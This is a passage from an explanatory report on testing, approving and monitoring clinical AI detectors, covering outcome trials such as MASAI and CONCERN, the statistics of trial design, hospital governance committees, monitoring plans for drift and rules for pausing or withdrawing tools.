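General warnings have limited effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that hospitals show users the probability of each output, teach them how the system works and make them feel accountable for their decisions. Dratsch's experiment did not test these measures, so a hospital that adopts them should then repeat part of the usability test to see whether users overrule more of the tool's mistakes.

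Staff also need practice in voicing disagreement with the software. Pesapane recommends that radiologists explain to colleagues in meetings why they have overruled it, and write a one-line note each time they disagree with it. After a year, these notes can show where the tool fails in that department and give the next group of users local examples to train on.

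## Trials that measure what happens to patients

A detector can pass its silent trial and usability test and still leave patients no better off. To find out whether it helps, investigators have to compare outcomes such as deaths, complications and days in hospital between similar patients treated with and without it.

### Why an accurate alarm may change nothing

An anomaly detection tool helps a patient only if it flags the patient, staff don't already know about the problem, someone responds in time, and the treatment works better when it starts early. Suppose 1,000 ward patients are going to deteriorate and the tool flags 490 of them. If staff already know about half, 245 remain. If staff respond promptly to 70% of those, about 172 patients get earlier treatment, and if earlier treatment saves one in ten of them, the tool prevents about 17 deaths. A model that flags 700 of the 1,000 would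 prevent about 25. If earlier treatment saved one in five instead, the original model would prevent about 34.

Staff often know that a patient is deteriorating before an alert appears. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes a failed pilot of Epic's Deterioration Index, a general risk score separate from its sepsis model. In a 30-bed unit, an icon on a patient list was meant to prompt the nurse in charge to check the patient. In the months before launch, clinicians typically acted about eight hours before the alert would have appeared. In the months after launch, they typically acted about six hours before it appeared. Nurses recorded seeing the alert in only 18.6% of cases. Among 301 high-risk patients, the death rate was 10.3% before launch and 13.1% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

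Early knowledge is also useless when earlier treatment doesn't help, as in the ovarian cancer trial mentioned earlier.

*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compares an AI model to a drug, which helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients. The paper uses the term "intervention ensemble" for the model plus everything needed to use it well. For an alarm, that includes the threshold, the person alerted and that person's response. If a hospital buys a successful model but leaves out the nurses who answered its alarms, it is using an untested ensemble.

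### What each design can prove

| Design | What investigators compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising patients | Patients assigned by chance to care with or without the tool | Staff who treat both groups may carry habits from one to the other |
| Randomising wards | Whole wards assigned by chance | Needs many wards, and patients move between them |
| Staggered rollout | Each hospital before and after its start date, and against those still waiting | A general improvement over time can look like an effect of the tool |
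| Threshold comparison | Patients scoring just above the alarm threshold and just below it | The result applies only to patients near the threshold |
| Before-and-after | The same hospital in two periods | Anything else that changed gets the credit or the blame |

Random assignment is valuable because it balances the groups on characteristics nobody measured as well as those in the records. It is expensive because deaths are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in deaths from p₁ to p₂, the usual formula is

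n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 4% of patients die and the tool cuts that by a fifth, to 3.2%, the trial needs about 8,500 patients in each group, or 17,000 in all. Randomising wards raises the number further, because patients on one ward share staff and habits and so tell investigators less than the same number of unrelated patients would. The total grows by a factor of

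1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike outcomes on the same ward are. With 800 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.001, the 17,000 become about 31,000.

Comparing patients on either side of the alarm threshold, a method called regression discontinuity, is an easier way to approximate randomisation. Patients who score just above the threshold are nearly identical to those just below it, but only the first group sets off an alarm. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 9,938 patients at one academic hospital that used the Deterioration Index. The alert was associated with a 10.4-point fall in a combined outcome of calls to the emergency team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This result is hard to interpret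 because an alert that brings a doctor to the bedside may simply replace a call to the emergency team.

### How a before-and-after comparison misleads

*Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues, 2016) notes that most earlier studies of electronic warning scores were before-and-after comparisons, which other events in the same period can badly distort. The timing of a purchase alone can also make a detector look effective. Suppose a hospital that averages ten cardiac arrests a year on its wards has 16 in one year by chance and buys a detector in response. If the number returns to ten the next year, arrests will have fallen by 38% even though the detector had no effect.

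Other treatment decisions can also affect the outcome a trial measures. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied automatic alerts from vital-sign monitors in two ward areas of a British hospital. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Over the same period, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. Those orders don't explain the fall in deaths, but they would lower the number of resuscitation calls, so a study that counted only those calls could report a success that came from the increase in orders.

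A recent, larger American comparison has the same weakness. According to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, and their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the Deterioration Index. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but after adjustment for the patients' risk the fall was 18%, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from differences between the two groups of patients. The adjustment can't account for differences that the records don't show. As with the fall in sepsis deaths after one hospital introduced Epic's alarm, the rate may have dropped partly because staff identified a larger number of mildly ill patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) stated that the system contributed to fewer deaths, but this study design can't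 establish that.

Sorting patients by how staff responded is worse still. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 ward admissions that triggered an alert. It counted patients as "guided" if staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours, and as usual care otherwise. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual-care group, or about 15 patients against 31. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone arrived, would count as usual care. If ten of the 31 arrests happened that way, excluding them would remove about two-thirds of the difference between the groups.

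### Mammography software before and after MASAI

An earlier generation of breast screening software was adopted first and tested later. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. These programs learned from labelled examples to mark possible cancers, and they became standard in the United States after insurers began paying extra for their use.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection software. After those seven adopted it, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues published another study in 2015, when images were digital and radiologists had years of practice with the software. Across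 more than 600,000 mammograms, sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Neither study was randomised, and centres that bought the software may have differed from the rest, but women had been having the extra biopsies for years before anyone measured the benefit.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a much better test. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with a single-condition detector. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and its risk score determined whether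 one or two of them read the scan.

The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening missed and that appears between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. This is a good choice because a tool can't lower the rate just by finding more harmless tumours. The trial had a non-inferiority design, in which the investigators decided in advance that the AI group's rate could be up to 20% higher than the control group's and still count as no worse.

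| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just inside the 20% limit, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by the agreed standard, but it did not show a reduction. Ecancer and other news outlets reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

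The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, cites from an earlier analysis. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers would not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some may be overdiagnosed. Sensitivity rises in either case. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, because if AI only found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer at the next screening.

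About 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm in each group, so the extra detections did not bring the rise in false alarms that American women had with the older software. Kohli also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and its comparison group had two radiologists read each mammogram. A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram would save less work and would need its own comparison.

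### Alarms for deteriorating ward patients

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor has the best-known evidence of any ward alarm. Every hour, it estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it raises an alarm when that chance reaches 8%. Its developers trained it on data from past patients, including 19,153 hospital stays in which the patient deteriorated. At the 8% threshold, it detects 49% of cases and raises one new alarm a day for every 35 patients.

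*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the staggered rollout of a risk-scoring system at 19 Californian hospitals. Ward staff never saw the score. Specially trained nurses working remotely read flagged patients' records and called a rapid-response nurse, who was available day and night and had no other patients. The analysis compared 15,487 stays in which a patient reached the alarm threshold at a hospital using the system with 28,462 such stays at hospitals not yet using it. By Kaiser Permanente's figures, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died within 30 days of reaching the threshold. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If the system and its nurses caused all of the adjusted reduction, they prevented about one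 death for every 31 flagged stays.

That would be a large benefit, but the study's design leaves room for doubt. Only the first three hospitals adopted the system in random order; practical and geographic considerations determined the order of the other 16. Many of the comparison patients also came from earlier years, including the year before the rollout began, so the result depends on how well the statistical model adjusted for the general trend over time. The check for harm covered only deaths and length of stay among patients who did not trigger an alarm, and left out needless tests and treatment. The comparison hospitals had neither the software nor the remote nurses, so measuring what the software itself added would require comparison hospitals with the same nurses and an ordinary points-based score.

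In 2024, Amol Verma and colleagues published a before-and-after comparison of CHARTwatch, the Toronto system described earlier, that also included patients on wards that never had the tool. On the CHARTwatch ward, deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00). On the other wards they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, a relative risk of 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). Dividing the first relative risk by the second gives 0.83, with a range of roughly 0.52 to 1.32, so the ward with the tool did not clearly improve more than the wards without it. If the palliative care team, which also received the alarms, saw dying patients sooner, some deaths would have been excluded from the count without anyone living longer.

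The largest randomised trial of a ward alarm tested CONCERN, a model that uses nurses' record-keeping. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more comments, and the software turns that pattern into a green, yellow or red icon that the whole team can see. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units and analysed 60,893 stays (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024); *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. There were 181 deaths in units with the icon and 265 in the others, and the adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon. Patients in units with the icon also went home sooner, but their risk of an unplanned move to intensive care was 25% higher.

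I would expect a result this large from a coloured icon to shrink on repetition, and the method gives a specific reason. 

Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only when it was the patient's first serious event, so they left out patients who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there. Such moves were more common in the units with the icon, so those units may have had more uncounted deaths. Counting every death, grouped by the unit that first admitted the patient, would show whether they did.

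NEJM Journal Watch reports raw death rates of 0.55% in the icon group and 0.95% in the comparison group, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. But the comparison group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the icon group only nine, so the raw difference may overstate the benefit. The adjusted risk reduction gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients.

In a second randomised trial, a display of risk trends did not change the main outcome, which combined deaths with emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested the display on an 85-bed heart ward over 10,422 visits. Staff had training but no set response to follow. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues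 acknowledge that sicker patients tended to be moved to those beds. The analysis dropped patients once they had moved, so it lost some of those with most to gain. In a children's intensive care unit, Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, in *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*, found a fall in cardiac arrests that chance could explain.

CONCERN and the heart-ward display both let staff decide how to respond, so the lack of a set response can't by itself explain why only one trial succeeded. The source of the signal may matter, because CONCERN alerts doctors to a nurse's worry that they may not share yet, whereas a display built on heart and breathing monitors may repeat what everyone at the bedside can already see.

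### Sepsis alarms and a heart-tracing alert

Few sepsis alarms have been tested in trials that measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, three of which measured what happened after the alarm came into use.

The largest of the three covers TREWS, a single-condition detector that monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment. All of these patients had alarms, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones. Doctors may confirm sepsis faster when the signs are plain or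 the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival. The result supports answering alarms promptly but can't show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

Two randomised trials in the same review measured how quickly patients were treated. In a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alarm, against 60.1% without it, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In an emergency department elsewhere, a warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients whose staff received the warning spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Both analyses covered only patients who had sepsis (574 and 598 respectively), so they don't show how many people without sepsis received antibiotics because of a false alarm.

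*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The software read each patient's ECG and warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. This trial is the closest parallel to a general alarm that something is wrong, because the warning did not specify a disease, although the model was trained on recorded patient deaths.

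Physicians in such trials know which patients have an alert, and the extra attention might help those patients even if the score is inaccurate. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* describes a 2026 review of heart-care trials that found 16% fewer deaths with AI, though many of the trials lacked a sham-AI control. In a sham control, the comparison group would receive equally frequent prompts unconnected to risk. This would separate the effect of the prediction from that of the prompt, but it would require deliberately giving staff useless alarms.

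### How many authorised devices have outcome evidence

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to count the studies of patient outcomes for every AI device authorised in the United States up to 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed for each device's name together with outcome terms, collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's product summaries, and looked for publications linked to those numbers.

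| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another stand-in measure as their main outcome, and companies sponsored 32. Only three involved radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices.

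The true number of tested devices is certainly higher. A trial that a university runs after a product goes on sale won't appear in the product's FDA summary. None of the 34 trials is known to have taken place in a single country outside the United States, so MASAI is almost certainly missing, even though its software, Transpara, has FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues also classify four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective, and say they could not open every summary. Some of the 1,357 devices, such as programs that measure the size of an organ, may not need an outcome trial at all. But the true number would have to be many times higher than the count for most devices to have evidence that patients benefit.

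In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 randomised trials published from 2018 to late 2023. Seventy (81%) had a favourable main result, 15 had no significant effect, and in one trial the AI did significantly worse than clinicians. Han and colleagues suspect that investigators publish successes more readily than failures. More than half of the trials measured how much disease clinicians found or how accurately they diagnosed it. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 of the 86 took place at a single centre. Of the 52 trials that timed the work, AI saved time in 18 and added time in 13.

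No detector trained only on normal data appears to have been tested in a randomised trial of patient outcomes. All the tools named in this section were trained on labelled diagnoses or recorded outcomes. Han and colleagues identified no strict anomaly detector in their review, though they did not specify the type of model for 14 systems. The closest study is a 2011 before-and-after study of Visensia, the vital-signs index, by Marilyn Hravnak and colleagues in Pittsburgh. They reported less instability among patients after nurses began using the index, but a change in vital signs over two short periods on one unit is weak evidence about survival.

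### Does every tool need a randomised trial?

The older mammography software is the best argument for requiring trials that measure patient outcomes. It looked accurate and made sense, and hospitals used it on millions of women before large studies found more biopsies and no clear benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues want evidence in stages: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and afterwards a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes that matter to them.

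Requiring 2,000 patients is not enough for trials of many alarms. With 1,000 patients in each group and a 4% death rate, a trial would reliably detect the tool's effect only if the tool roughly halved deaths. The requirement could therefore produce a series of inconclusive trials, which makers might present as proof of safety and critics as proof of failure.

Opponents of a universal rule also point out that software changes faster than trials finish, so the tested version may be obsolete by the time the results appear. But the old result is still a reasonable guide as long as the new version flags nearly the same patients on stored data and staff respond in the same way. For image-reading tools, Han and colleagues object that if the question is only accuracy, reading the same scans with and without the software answers it better than randomising patients, because the two groups are then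 identical.

A workable rule can depend on what happens when the tool is wrong.

| Use | Evidence before routine use |
|---|---|
| Checking image quality, or reordering a worklist on which a radiologist still reads every scan | Silent trial, then a check of waiting times for flagged and unflagged patients |
| Prompting a second look, with low-risk follow-up | Staggered rollout in random order, recording deaths, tests and workload for all patients |
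| Prompting drugs, invasive tests or a move to intensive care | Trial that randomises patients or wards |
| Ruling patients out, or replacing one of the readers | Randomised trial with a limit on extra missed disease set in advance, as in MASAI |

A hospital could rely on a trial done elsewhere if its patients, alert threshold and response to alerts are similar to those in the trial. For very rare diseases, a trial may never be large enough, and it is safer to use the tool only to prompt a second look and to leave ordinary care unchanged when it raises no alert.

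For the second row, good evidence takes little extra work, because most hospital groups have to install a tool in stages, and drawing lots for the order turns an ordinary rollout into an experiment. Kaiser's installation teams could not travel freely between 19 hospitals, but Kaiser could have drawn lots within each region. Eight wards are too few for chance to balance well, so a single hospital of that size would do better to join others installing the same tool and agree with them on the outcomes before the first ward goes live.

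## Hospital approval, monitoring and withdrawal

A hospital needs someone to decide whether to switch a tool on, however strong the evidence from elsewhere, and someone with the authority to switch it off. One committee can do both jobs.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The main American guidance on such committees is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates. The two organisations suggest drawing members from the hospital's executives, its compliance, IT, privacy and patient safety staff, the clinicians concerned, and people the tools will affect, including patients. Someone with technical expertise should lead the work, and the hospital's board should receive regular updates. An existing committee can fill this role. Clinicians who have promoted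 a tool should present the evidence for it but not vote, since a team can easily relax its own targets, as happened in Toronto.

The committee already has the hospital's own results from stored data, the silent trial and the usability test. From the maker it needs answers to questions like these, most of which come from a checklist in Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), written for British imaging departments:

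- Which patients is the tool validated for? The College wants this in writing.
- How accurate has it been in ordinary use, and does accuracy differ by sex, age or ethnicity?
- Will the maker help with a local test, and with another after each update?
- What is in its plan for monitoring the product after sale?
- Does it collect incident reports from all its customers and pass them on?

For the imaginary head-scan detector, the approval might read:

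> The emergency department may use version 4.2 for adults, on the two scanners in the silent trial, at the threshold tested there. The lead radiologist runs the monitoring plan and can pause the tool without asking the committee. The maker gives 30 days' notice of any update, and the hospital can refuse it. This approval lapses after 12 months unless the committee renews it.

The expiry date matters because otherwise a mediocre tool stays in use until somebody finds the time to argue for removing it.

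### Which expectations are binding

Most of what accreditors and professional bodies have published is voluntary.

| Expectation | Country | Binding on hospitals? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | United States | No |
| Joint Commission certification | United States | No |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | United States | No; ten pilot sites start in 2027 |
| Royal College of Radiologists guidance | United Kingdom | No, though it describes some legal duties |
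| Inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation | Great Britain | Yes, since October 2024 |
| Reports of deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | United States | Yes |

The National Law Review confirms that the Joint Commission's guidance does not bind hospitals. A court could still treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

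The Joint Commission's certification covers a hospital's governance, data management, work on bias, monitoring and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It does not validate any product, so a certified hospital may still be running a poor sepsis alarm. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the ACR's newer radiology programme launched in December and will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI.

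The British inventory must list the software's maker, brand and current version, and the years in which the department installed the software and that version. For monitoring, the department should record exact dates for the software and the scanners, because a year is too coarse. If alarms double in the second week of May, for example, the department needs to know whether an update arrived on the 8th.

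### A monitoring plan with numbers

The Royal College divides monitoring into people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool receives the right scans and returns results promptly) and product (whether it finds the disease). The plan below covers all three for a department that takes 400 head scans a day and uses tool B from the earlier example, which has 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At 1% prevalence, 28 of the 2,800 scans taken each week show the condition. The tool flags about 20 of those, misses eight and raises 83 false alarms.

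| Measure | How often | Expected | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible scans the tool did not process | Daily | Under 1% | Above 1% |
| Alarms | Weekly | 103 | Below 72 or above 133 |
| Marked scans opened within 30 minutes | Weekly | 95% | Below 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Every four weeks | 19% | Below 13% |
| Share of diagnosed patients whom the tool flagged | Every 13 weeks | 70% | Below 63% |
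| Missed cases in 100 unflagged scans | Every four weeks | None or one | Two or more |

The alarm limits are set three standard deviations either side of the expected weekly count of 103. If alarms arrive independently, the standard deviation is about the square root of that count, or 10, and chance alone would breach the limits about once in seven years. Scan numbers also vary with holidays and icy pavements, so a hospital should widen the limits to fit the variation in its silent trial.

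Weekly counts reveal large faults quickly, but smaller ones can go unnoticed for weeks. If the average weekly count rose from 103 to 120, the count in any given week would have only about an 11% chance of exceeding the limit of 133. A four-week total would have a 63% chance of exceeding its limit of 473.

The positive predictive value takes little extra work to track here because a second radiologist already reads every marked scan. One week's alarms give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to act on, and four weeks' alarms give about 4. A fall may be due to lower prevalence rather than worse software. If prevalence dropped from 1% to 0.7%, the value would fall from 19% to 14% with sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

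### Looking for missed cases

Among 10,000 patients, tool B misses 30 and leaves 9,633 unflagged in all, so about one unflagged scan in 321 hides a missed case. A radiologist who re-reads 100 of them at random has a 73% chance of finding none:

(1 − 1/321)^100 = 0.73

Suppose the tool's sensitivity then falls from 70% to 40%. The number of missed cases doubles, but there is still a 54% chance that the same sample would contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding even one missed case at the original 70% sensitivity, the radiologist would need to read about 960 scans. Estimating the rate of missed cases to within half its value would require finding about 15 of them, so the radiologist would need to read about 4,900 scans, which would take 410 hours at five minutes each.

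An easier method is for staff to list everyone who received the diagnosis, using radiologists' reports and later records, and check whether the tool flagged them. Over 13 weeks, this gives about 364 patients and, for a sensitivity of 70%, a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. It can't include patients whom both the tool and the doctors missed, who are in the most danger.

Staff therefore still need random samples, but they can draw some of them from the unflagged scans with the highest scores. If half the missed cases had scores in the top tenth of unflagged scans, about one scan in 64 in that group would be a missed case, and a sample of 100 would have a 79% chance of including at least one. The hospital should also sample the remaining scans and weight the two results by the size of each group. Otherwise it would overstate the number of missed cases and learn nothing about those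 with low scores.

### The Royal College's collapsed-lung audit

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for a tool that detects only collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the simple version, staff review every X-ray the tool flags and calculate the positive predictive value. They also check whether emergency doctors had recorded the finding before the radiologist's report arrived. The fuller version uses language software to search all the reports for collapsed lungs, and a radiologist decides any case where the report and the tool's result differ.

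The department starts the audit during the silent trial, when it can also calculate an "enhanced detection rate":

extra cases found by the tool ÷ all confirmed cases

If there were 200 confirmed collapsed lungs and the tool flagged eight that the original reports had missed, those eight would be 4% of the total. The tool could have added at most that much, because a radiologist might have dismissed some of the eight alarms.

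The protocol counts an X-ray as correctly unflagged when the tool and the report agree that the lung is normal. If both miss an abnormality, the audit still counts the result as correct, so it will somewhat overestimate the tool's sensitivity. The College accepts less thorough checking when the aim is only to detect change over time, provided the method stays the same.

Its example of a warning sign is a rise in disagreement between the tool and the radiologists from 3% to 8% over two audits. Chance could easily produce that difference with 100 cases in each audit, but probably not with 200. Falling disagreement also deserves attention. Once the tool is live, radiologists see its answer before they finish their reports, and they may agree with it more often because they have stopped checking.

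### When treatment makes a right alarm look false

Monitoring is harder for tools that predict an event, because staff may prevent it. Suppose 40 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra help, and a detector flags 30 of them among its 100 alarms. Nurses and doctors respond, and ten of the 30 recover without becoming seriously ill.

| | If nobody had responded | In the hospital's records |
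|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by deterioration | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 20% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 30 of 40 | 20 of 30 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 67% |

The ten alarms that did the most good now count as false, so the tool appears to perform worse when staff respond well. A hospital that raised the alarm threshold in response would lose some of those rescues, and a maker that used these records to update the model would train it to classify the ten patients' readings as harmless.

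The opposite distortion is also possible. In Houston, sepsis alarms may have prompted the orders that made patients count as sepsis cases. If so, false alarms would appear in the records as true ones.

This problem affects scans much less, because a brain bleed stays on the image however quickly the surgeon operates. For ward alarms, reviewers can judge whether the patient needed help from the notes available at the time, without knowing what happened next. They can also compare flagged patients with patients who had similar scores in the silent trial, when staff saw no alarms. Hiding a random share of live alarms would give a more reliable answer, but this is hard to defend once the hospital believes the alarms save lives.

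### What causes drift

Drift is a change in performance over time, which can happen even when the software stays the same. A new scanner or image-processing program can alter the contrast of every image. Laboratories replace their tests, as the Toronto hospital did with troponin. The mix of patients on the ward also changes when doctors refer different patients or a new disease arrives.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women whom a single-condition detector flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. The detector was the same, but the upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images. The site set a new threshold for the upgraded system, which brought the rate back to an acceptable level while sensitivity stayed high.

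In another of the College's cases, the update was to the AI tool, which counts and measures lung nodules on CT scans. Staff compared the old and new versions' results on the same scans. The number of nodules differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. The comparison doesn't establish which version was right, so the new one may have been an improvement. But if the old version analysed a patient's earlier scan and the new version analysed a later one, a nodule could appear to have grown when it hadn't. Re-running the earlier scan on the new version would prevent that.

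A hospital can check for changes in the tool's software by keeping a fixed set of a few hundred stored scans and running every new version on them before accepting it. This test can't show the effect of a new scanner, because the stored scans came from the old one. After a scanner change, the department also needs to run the tool for a short period on new images, with its results hidden from clinicians.

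### A child's scan that the tool did not assess

The College also describes a case in which an emergency department used a tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. The tool was authorised only for adults. A child with a brain bleed was scanned during a busy shift, but the tool did not prioritise the scan. The radiographer who took it noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming the software would flag it. The radiologist found the bleed several hours later. The College calls the case both a hypothetical illustration and an anonymised clinical example, so it is best read as a plausible chain of events.

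None of the usual accuracy figures would have revealed the problem, because the tool never assessed the scan. The alarm count and positive predictive value would have looked normal, and a test of sensitivity in adults would have been unaffected. A daily list of scans that the tool had not processed would have included the child's. The radiographer's silence is the more worrying of the two failures, because the radiographer would presumably have phoned before the hospital had the tool.

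The department kept the tool for adults and changed its system so that every child's head scan goes to the top of the list. This is a sensible fix because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory. The College cites research that could not establish, for 41% of AI imaging devices, whether they were suitable for children.

### Checking one model against five others

The audits described so far find problems weeks after they occur. The Stanford HAI system mentioned earlier, in which five other models of different designs check a brain-bleed detector's result, works while the radiologist is reading the scan. The software reports what percentage of the five models agree with the detector. The radiologist can then trust the result more, look again or ask a colleague. The method needs only the detector's output, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose workings the maker keeps secret.

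In Stanford's test, the warnings were most useful when the detector had reported a bleed, and tool B's figures illustrate why. If the five models raised a warning for half of the detector's errors and 5% of its correct results, then among tool B's 367 alarms per 10,000 patients, they would warn about 149 of the 297 false ones and only three or four of the true ones. Among its 9,633 unflagged scans, they would warn about 15 missed cases and 480 healthy patients, or 32 needless warnings for each useful one.

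Four or five models worked best, and using more than about a quarter of the training data helped little. Most failures involved very faint bleeds or scans containing something that closely resembled a bleed. The method's performance also varied by sex, age and race.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they have all learned from similar patients. Six models trained on adults could agree about a child's scan and all be wrong. The method also needs labelled scans for each new condition, so it cannot be used for a strict anomaly detector meant to catch anything unusual, although a hospital could compare several such detectors in a similar way. The method may be most useful for detecting drift early. If average agreement falls in the week after a scanner upgrade, staff have a reason to investigate before any diagnoses come back.

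### Pausing, retuning and withdrawing

The committee should write its rules for stopping before launch, when nobody yet has a reputation to protect.

| Action | When |
|---|---|
| Pause at once | A death or serious injury that the tool may have contributed to; alarms more than double in a day; the tool processes the wrong patients |
| Investigate, with the tool running | Any measure crosses its limit in the monitoring plan |
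| Retune the threshold | Sick patients still score higher than well ones as reliably as before, but all the scores have shifted |
| Return to the maker for retraining | The tool has become worse at telling sick patients from well ones |
| Withdraw | The repaired version fails a new silent trial; the maker cannot explain a serious fault; or alarms no longer change anyone's care |

The most important technical judgement in the table is whether the scores have shifted or the ranking has broken, because retuning the threshold can fix only the first. Retuning was appropriate after the mammography upgrade. When the Toronto kidney detector's AUROC fell to 0.50, it ranked patients no better than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful. A hospital that responds to extra alarms by raising the threshold may bring the weekly count back to 103 but miss many more patients, so it should check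 sensitivity before and after the change.

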